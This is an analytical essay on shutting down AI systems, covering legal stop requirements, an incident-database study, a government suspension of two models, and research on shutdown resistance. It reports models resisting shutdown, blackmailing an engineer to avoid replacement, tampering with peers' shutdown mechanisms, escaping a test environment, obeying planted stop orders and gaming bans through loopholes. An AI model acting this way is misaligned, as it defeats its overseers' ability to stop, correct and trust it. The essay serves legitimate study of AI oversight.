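The European Union's AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in. The organisation using the system must have someone oversee it, and must suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think the system poses certain risks.

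Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. The Act also doesn't require a stop button to be independent of the system. The purchasing assistant's own off button might satisfy the wording, even though the assistant could delay the button's message.

A "safe state" is also harder to achieve than it sounds. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical systems, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. As the air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

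Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause similar trouble. If the manager halts the purchasing assistant after it has cancelled the old paper supplier but before it has signed with a new one, the office runs out of paper. To stop the agent safely, people would first have to close or hand over its tasks in progress, which takes time and may require the agent's cooperation.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system.

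### Four questions about any switch

Perez thinks "kill switch" is a misleading term because it makes stopping sound like a single mechanical act. He judges an arrangement for stopping a machine by asking what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the decision, and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator's stop button is simple to use. It halts the whole machine, and anyone may press it. The danger is usually visible, and common sense is enough to recognise it.

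Refineries are harder to shut down safely because an abrupt halt can release the gas that people want to contain. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, relying on instrument readings. The worker who first notices the danger may not have the authority to act. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one.

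Stopping one train affects those behind it, so a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations usually only alerts the driver. The driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

AI agents combine these difficulties. The developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the servers can each stop part of the system, but none may be able to stop all of it. The company that profits from the system also largely judges whether there is enough evidence to stop it, and the system may tamper with that evidence. Users may see the harm without knowing what caused it.

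Perez describes six ways a stop can fail:

1. An agent sells a person's investments faster than she can read the confirmations. She could stop it, but the sales have already gone through.
2. An agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home. The child sees the danger but has no account with which to stop it.
3. An agent diverts electricity to its own computing and knocks out the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't bring back the water, which takes days to return.
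4. A system gets around a safeguard on another model and uses that model to cause a catastrophe. It may resist a stop, and the evidence for stopping it may be hard to find.
5. An ordinary assistant drifts away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a stop by itself.
6. A pilot continues a landing that the rules say he should abandon. Nothing prevents him from stopping, but he doesn't.

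Resistance explains the failure in only the fourth of these scenarios, and only partly. An external switch mainly addresses resistance. A plain mechanical button on the oven could also help the child, but an external switch wouldn't restore the water or reverse the sales. Those cases need backups, spending limits or delays before a transaction becomes final. The six scenarios don't show how common each failure is, so Perez turned to records of real incidents.

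### What stopped harmful systems

The nonprofit-run AI Incident Database collects public reports of harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez took the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version, used 80 to develop his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

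In 972 of these incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, people and institutions usually stopped it. Companies or other private bodies withdrew the system in 76 cases, agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch in the usual sense, stopped it in only 32.

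In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody used a stop, one existed and somebody could have used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez separated cases in which nobody had the legal authority to use an available means from cases in which the means didn't exist.

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
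|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy of the system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In all, authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, or 80%. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented errors and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it, so a better off switch would have made no difference.

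The pattern is reversed for agents, but this is weaker support for building more switches than it seems. Of the 30 agents for which a technical stop was missing, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The missing stop was also not always a switch. In a fatal 2016 crash, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The car needed to detect the danger, and an emergency button on a remote server would not have helped.

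Incidents involving agents were also more likely to end in a stop, at 32% compared with 18% for other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because these machines are more dangerous.

### How far to trust the count

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

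(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Perez reports 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 63% and 41%. He notes that kappa can look low when most incidents belong in one category, as they do here.

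Two language models can agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed and changed the classification of five. He had chosen difficult and serious cases, so the error rate across the whole collection is probably lower, but nobody has measured it. He resolved disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and decided those about agents and physical harm himself. His main results also hold when he counts only the incidents on which the models agreed.

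The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on Perez's rule of classifying harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as faked videos, as gaps in the law. He grants that it isn't technically feasible to screen such content reliably before it appears, so another reader could count many of these cases as technical gaps. There is also no measure of how often the models would have agreed on this distinction.

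The database may omit companies that quietly stop a system before it hurts anyone, which makes stops look rarer than they are. The 80% figure also depends on what counts as a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez didn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. The figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five harmful systems kept running indefinitely.

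### When nobody presses the button

In 340 of the incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Even the simplest switches can go unused. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. An employee eventually pressed it, but the man died ten days later.

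Professionals with clear instructions fail as well. If an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is much too fast, airlines require pilots to abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. The pilots have the training, authority and means to go around, but most of them have probably continued unstable approaches before and landed safely, which makes the rule easier to ignore.

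Automation bias leads some people who supervise AI to trust a system even when it is wrong, while algorithm aversion leads others to overrule it when it is right. Supervisors' attention also fades when they watch a system that rarely goes wrong.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose the purchasing assistant does something dangerous on one day in 1,000, and a monitor correctly classifies 99% of dangerous days and 99% of safe days. Over 100,000 days, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous days but also raise 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, and a manager who had stopped the assistant ten times for nothing might well ignore the next alarm.

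In a 2022 study that Perez cites, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by requiring a check that people can't perform. The overseers may also become what legal scholars call "liability sponges", people who take the blame when something goes wrong without having had any real control.

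These failures can be avoided. After the death on the escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case proves little, but the result is encouraging for a cheap measure. Aviation has added automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. The software around an AI system could also stop the system first and then call a person, so that inattention would cause a delay instead of an accident. But the software would have to recognise the danger without help, and each false alarm would interrupt people's work.

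### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to go offline. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on June 9. Fable was the same model as Mythos, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had some of these safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

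On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report cited by Perez. The order didn't require the company to cut off Americans, but it withdrew both models from everyone because, it said, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

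Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Because the government disclosed no specific finding about national security, outsiders had little basis for judging whether the stop was an overreaction or a sensible precaution.

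The authority for the order was just as unclear. The government used export controls and never published the order or stated its exact legal basis. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although it had only a voluntary agreement with the government.

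Access returned in stages. The *New York Times* reported on June 26 that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method that the researchers had demonstrated, regained full access on June 30 and made Fable available worldwide again on July 1. Even customers whom the order didn't cover went without the public model for 19 days, and such interruptions do more harm as people come to depend on these systems.

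Perez uses the episode to show that a working switch answers only the first of his four questions. Anthropic could cut off access within hours, though not as selectively as the order required. The two sides still disagreed about who should decide, what evidence was enough, and whose judgment of the model's safety should prevail.

Lieu's office cites the episode as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which would have set a timetable for reconsidering the order. Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration by June 14 and would have had an answer by June 19, with silence counting as an answer. But the bill might not have allowed the order. It allows emergency orders only after an incident has occurred, and a weakness that researchers find in a safeguard isn't sabotage, concealment, mass harm or a system pursuing its own goal.

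The draft also sets no conditions for ending an order. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, based on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in 2020, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. Under the AI bill, a company could comply with an order at once and still not know what it had to fix to return its system to service.

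## Do AI systems resist being stopped?

People need to protect a stop button more carefully if the system would work against it. If the purchasing assistant stops whenever the manager tells it to, its own off button is enough, and she can call the bank only in emergencies. The main arguments for expecting resistance predate today's language models. Researchers have since begun to test the models, and the results only partly support those arguments.

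### The argument from instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and Bostrom, in 2012, argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Applying the thesis to shutdown gives an argument with five steps, most of which Thorstad spells out.

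1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, because intelligence doesn't favour some goals over others.
2. Whatever the goal, the agent is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running.
3. Agents with a wide range of goals are therefore likely to protect their own operation.
4. A shutdown would end that operation, so they are likely to avoid being shut down.
5. They are likely to do so even when carrying on would lead to a catastrophe.

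An assistant has the same reason to keep running whether it cares only about stationery or about world peace. Thornley's theorem makes steps 3 and 4 precise, but only for an agent that already prefers the outcome without a shutdown. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### Why a useful means may not be a likely one

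Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the move from step 2 to step 3. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on how much time and effort that would take, how likely it is to succeed, and what else the agent could do. A billion dollars might help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much of his time and might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it gathered resources first.

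To find out how much of the thesis holds, Gallow grants step 1 and imagines a superintelligent agent that assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out. The agent takes the action whose possible results are worth most on average. In a single decision, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, so if it can only shut down or carry on, it has a 50% chance of choosing each.

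With three or more options, the odds can be uneven, because some actions leave more to chance than others. Gallow measures this by

√(Σ *P*(*W*)²)

where *P*(*W*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *W*. An action with one certain outcome scores 1, and an action with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. An average over several random values tends to be middling, so an action with a high score is more often the best one available, and also more often the worst. The effect is modest. In one example with three actions, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable one and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Nor does this clearly favour survival, since a novel and disruptive agent may leave less to chance by ending its own life than by protecting it.

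Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that leave more choices for later. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the first bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Defenders of the thesis can best reply by appealing to the bias towards later choices. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while an assistant that carries on can later choose freely among nine others. If the assistant values all ten at random, the one it values most is among the nine 90% of the time. Gallow distinguishes keeping choices open from seeking survival or power, but allows that they may overlap in particular decisions. A decision about one's own shutdown looks like such a case. But the result assumes that desires are random, and Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the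 claim that a catastrophe is likely.

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument considers one goal at a time. The purchasing assistant may have the goal of keeping the cupboard full and also the goal of respecting the manager's wishes. Carrying on after she tells it to stop would serve the first goal but defeat the second, so predicting what it will do requires knowing how much weight it gives each. Step 5 is harder still to defend, because a catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people. For that step to hold, the agent would have to place no value on human welfare or wishes, or value something else more, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't establish either.

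People who expect AI systems to resist being stopped can answer that a system will stop only if respecting people's wishes matters more to it than its task. If an assistant gives finishing an order a weight of 10 and obeying a request to stop a weight of 3, it finishes the order. An agent that values human welfare may also continue towards a catastrophe because it doesn't believe the warning. Both answers depend on what the system learned in training.

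### What training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) replace random desires with goals that fit an agent's training. They consider every set of rewards under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both goals that fit this training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

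Now suppose the agent meets a new situation in which one action shuts it down and every other action leads to states it never visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar pair up the goals it might have learned. Suppose each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, so that a state where the agent can stay forever is worth ten times its reward. Under one possible goal, the agent gets 100 once for being shut down and 5 per step for staying in such a state, so it compares 100 with 50 and shuts down. Swapping the two rewards gives another goal, under which the agent compares 5 with 1,000 and carries on. Both goals fit the training equally well because neither state occurred in it.

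If there are *n* states to which the agent can keep returning, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with *n* others that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on, which is half if there is one such state and 90% if there are nine. Krakovna and Kramar turn this fraction into a prediction by assuming that training picks one of the goals at random. They list this as a simplification, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative and that later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones.

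Thorstad uses the example of an albino snake to argue against the assumption that choices in new situations are random. If training put no constraint on behaviour in new situations, a person who came across the snake would become less likely to walk away with each added option, such as stealing it, killing it or frightening children with it. A trained system can recognise theft in an unfamiliar case, and it may likewise recognise a new shutdown request and honour it, particularly if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

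But a system can also carry over the wrong lesson, as the agent in CoinRun did. Thorstad grants that training may include little experience with shutdown requests, while agents get plenty of practice at finishing tasks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives some evidence that an unwanted attitude can carry over to new situations. The researchers trained models on examples in which an AI treats its own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. The examples with the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing had the strongest effect. In one scenario, a model working at a university help desk argued clearly for its own continuation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

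Krakovna and Kramar's fraction therefore does not estimate how often real systems will resist. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

### Unclear instructions

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested thirteen language models. As Thorstad describes it, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a small program to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that the next use of the program would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

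*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a peak of 97%, but for a different version of the experiment, which explicitly told models not to interfere with the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues tried several wordings of this instruction and placed it either in the user's message or in the developer's general instructions to the model. These variations may explain why the peak was so high even though similar instructions often helped.

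In the version Thorstad reports, a user message telling models to comply with shutdown lowered resistance to 0% in GPT-5, 2% in o3 and 72% in Grok 4. When the message added that they should comply even if this interfered with their current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When it put shutdown ahead of every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

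Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. The shutdown notice arrived before the model had handed in any answers, so shutting down meant failing the task. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Looking at a file first or handing in answers early counted as noncompliance, so their criterion was stricter than Palisade's.

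| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve them, but allow a shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| The same, but shutdown comes before everything else, and the way to comply is to keep fetching problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |

With the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

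The last row shows that raising the stakes didn't bring resistance back. Thorstad concludes from this row that telling a model the reason for a shutdown removes its resistance, but the clearer instructions had already brought compliance to 100%, so the news about the replacement could not have improved compliance.

Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it was confused about its job. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it always wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the real challenge.

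One commenter on the post thought the original instructions were clear enough, and asked whether you would hide your pen if someone told you to take a maths quiz and to let a visitor take the pen. A reply compared the test to an escape room. If a player finds the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game, the player may well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

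Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. In their own test, it worked better than Palisade's clearer instructions. This is a practical problem for the office, because the manager can't run a thousand trials to find out which way of saying "stop" the assistant will follow.

### Finishing the task

Clearer instructions removed the resistance but not the motive behind it. Another commenter on the post argued that the models had noticed that a shutdown would interfere with their task, and complied only because they currently prioritize explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a task might encourage, and longer training on difficult tasks may make such shortcuts more attractive.

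The reply distinguished a system that protects itself because of the task it has just received from one that seeks to survive in any setting. In the first case, the people who give the task can also tell the system to rank obedience above it. The commenter answered that this distinction is not very reassuring, because a system with no lasting wish to survive could still work out in every session that shutdown would interfere with its task. Both accept that the system's pursuit of its task explains much of what happened in the maths test.

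*ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley, tests whether AI systems resist being stopped during ordinary work. The researchers took records of AI agents writing software, cut each record off at some point and inserted an order to stop. The model then had to respond as if it had done the work so far. They used 50 records from each of two collections of standard test tasks and 50 from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with an AI. Testing seven models with six kinds of order at ten positions in each record gave 63,000 trials. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the order's digital signature.

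Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the test tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on those in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. These rates are far below those in the maths test, although the models had unfinished work here too.

Another AI model sorted the disobedient responses by the reason given. On SWE-chat, about 26% put the task first, 21% called the order suspicious and 8% said the work was nearly done. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half gave no reason. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and should stop immediately, Kimi K3 treated the order as a deadline and responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

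The pattern across orders also suggests that models disobey in order to finish the task. In all three collections, they disobeyed least when told that the team had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat, they disobeyed 0.3% of these messages, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. Cancelling the task leaves nothing to finish, but it would presumably not remove a general tendency to keep running.

Doubts about who sent an order explain only some of the disobedience. On SWE-chat, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the check had confirmed the signature. But this figure includes some responses in which the model seems to have chosen the wrong option by mistake. In about 18% of all disobedient responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop, without asking for more time, and then selected "postpone".

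Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Once the order had appeared, the average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as for transcripts of real use. The low rate on SWE-chat is therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test.

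The method can't detect a model that keeps people from giving the order to stop, as an assistant might do by sending cheerful reports. It also tests only goals that a model receives in the conversation, and a model might more strongly defend goals it picked up in training.

### Self-preservation

If a model resists shutdown to preserve itself, and not just to finish its work, it should still resist after the work is done. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this by sending the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. The models also showed no reaction to being told they would be wiped. Together, these results suggest that any self-preservation drive was too weak to affect the models' behavior in that setting.

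The strongest evidence that AI systems do resist comes from a 2025 experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company. According to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, the model could read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports that leading models did so in 65% to 96% of runs in which their goals also conflicted with the company's.

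Lynch and colleagues then removed the conflict by giving the model no particular goal and saying that its replacement would have the same objectives. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Lynch and colleagues describe models writing that self-preservation was critical, that the replacement might not really share their goals, or that their shutdown must be bad because they had been good for the company. They suspect that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. The story also supplied both a motive and a compromising secret, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

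*Existential Indifference* describes a test by Matteo Migliarini and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to isolating self-interest. A model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another. In one version, the model is the software in use, and in the other, it is the proposed replacement. The researchers infer a bias if the model invents drawbacks of switching when it could be replaced but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement. A desire to finish a task wouldn't produce that difference.

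Other results depend heavily on how the situation is described. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions called the situation a game. The other four models shown never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials for each condition.

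Models' stated preferences are weaker evidence of whether they resist being stopped than their actions are. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which the AI researcher Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals. They also found that more training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. But a model that picks "keep running" on a questionnaire may be repeating what people or fictional robots usually say.

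Some models also protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists cases in which models inflated another model's scores or tampered with its shutdown mechanism, often without any explicit incentive. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this behaviour, which might come from a broader aversion to shutdown or from imitating human loyalty.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study received a high rating on the last criterion. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations,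 not that the risk is small. The reviewers also warn that they chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking results.

### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can also stop too readily. A paper seller could hide a line in a product page saying that management wants all ordering to stop, and an AI ordering assistant that obeyed it would leave the office without supplies. Perez notes that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders.

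Biyani and colleagues planted false stop orders in files and search results that agents read while working on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. These agents could not check signatures. The researchers also measured how often the same models disobeyed genuine stop orders, with and without the signature check.

| Model | Disobeyed genuine orders, with check | Disobeyed genuine orders, without check | Obeyed planted orders, without check |
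|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without the check on who sent an order, models that obeyed genuine orders also tended to obey false ones, and the models that most often ignored genuine orders were mostly hard to fool. Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of the genuine orders, but this may reflect sensible caution about a message from an unverified sender. With the check, it disobeyed none in these tasks. A low rate of resistance can therefore mean that a model is easy to fool, and a high rate in a test without proof of identity is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

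AI agents sometimes follow instructions from people other than their owners. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), researchers had such people ask agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked plainly suspicious. An agent that follows any harmless-looking request might well stop if a stranger politely asked it to.

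Signatures can help, but they also make it harder for people without a key to stop the assistant when they have a good reason to. If it starts placing hundreds of orders while the manager is on holiday, and a colleague notices and tells it to stop, the assistant won't be able to distinguish that colleague from an impostor.

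## Can a boundary be drawn that holds?

Even a perfectly obedient system can do harm if people put its boundary in the wrong place, as happened when the purchasing assistant placed ten orders of $499. To see how much trouble the boundary itself causes, suppose that the developers and the office both sincerely want it to work.

### From answering to acting

Suppose the office takes away the assistant's ability to place orders, so that it only gives advice. The manager asks what she should do next, and it tells her to buy toner from a certain supplier. She does so, reports the result and asks again. If she keeps following its advice, she will place the same orders that an agent would have placed. A colleague can automate her part with a short program that sends each answer to the supplier and each result back to the assistant. The assistant and the program then act together as an agent, even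 though the assistant itself hasn't changed. The developers can't rule this out through the assistant's design alone, because the change happens outside it.

A rule against agents would also need to define "agent". In the discussion under *Tools want to become agents*, one commenter thought a robot vacuum cleaner was not an agent, while another recalled that a well-known AI textbook uses it as an example of one.

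In the post itself, Armstrong argues that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she controls. One of those resources is the tool, which may be cleverer than anything else she has. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to make the tool an agent that pursues it. This step need not be explicit. The plan could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

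A tool that scores plans by the effects of displaying them would also favor a disguised version of this one. In an example from the discussion, "Make me an agent and give me resources" scores badly because somebody will object. The same plan described as "how to give everyone a hug and a pony" scores well because nobody objects until it is too late, so the tool ranks the misleading version first.

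One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. The reply was that the system could be ranking plans by quality, as tools do, with "use this software as an agent" at the top of the list. The reply seems right, but the label matters little, because people who carry out the plan will get an agent whatever they called the system that proposed it.

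Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for directions to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that Google's engineers had narrowed the search by hand to routes on a map, and that narrowing a search safely is the hard part. Both points are fair, and together they show that Armstrong's argument applies to a tool that searches through plans of every kind, including plans about itself. It doesn't apply to a purchasing tool that can only name an item, a quantity and a supplier, because that tool cannot propose its own promotion.

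More general tools are harder to keep in their category. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, allow that agency might emerge almost inevitably in sufficiently capable systems, even those designed to avoid it, like the Scientist AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training systems to be more effective also makes them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and another OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. But testers had given both models a task and the means to act, so these cases are weak evidence that a pure predictor would start acting by itself.

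### Closing one loophole at a time

Developers can ban particular actions as they come across them, instead of banning a whole category such as agents. Suppose an office scores its AI assistant on how much money it saves. The assistant finds it can save $400 a month by threatening a supplier with a false bad review. The office manager finds out, and the developers add a heavy penalty for threats. The assistant now asks for a discount and mentions in the same email that it is about to write its review, which saves $390. The developers ban any mention of reviews in negotiations. The assistant then posts the bad review first and takes it down after the supplier cuts its price, which saves $380.

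Honest bargaining would save only $120. Each ban has cost the assistant $10, but giving up this kind of trick would cost it another $260, so it has a reason to try every trick worth more than $120 before bargaining honestly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers penalise the plan a system considers best, the next best is often the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. The article gives the example of a system that aims to produce human happiness, which its designers try to correct with a series of fixes. They might forbid it to give people drugs, for instance, and then find that it plans to stimulate people's brains electrically.

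Repeated bans may also leave the worst loopholes open. Developers can only ban the tricks they notice, so those that survive several rounds tend to be the hardest to see.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests treating each ban as information that could help the system form more general ones. An assistant that learned this way could conclude from the first ban that people object to extortion, and not merely to the word "unless". But nobody can yet guarantee that a system will apply such a lesson correctly to new cases.

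A cruder remedy is to remove something that all the tricks require. If the assistant can send suppliers only a standard price request and can't post reviews, none of the three tricks is possible. But the office also loses whatever it would have gained from honest bargaining.

### What a compute threshold measures

No single number measures how dangerous a model is, so lawmakers have relied on the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold in dollars, at $100 million worth of computing power. If the price of computing halved, a model that now costs $150 million to train would cost $75 million and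 fall outside the bill, unless officials updated the definition.

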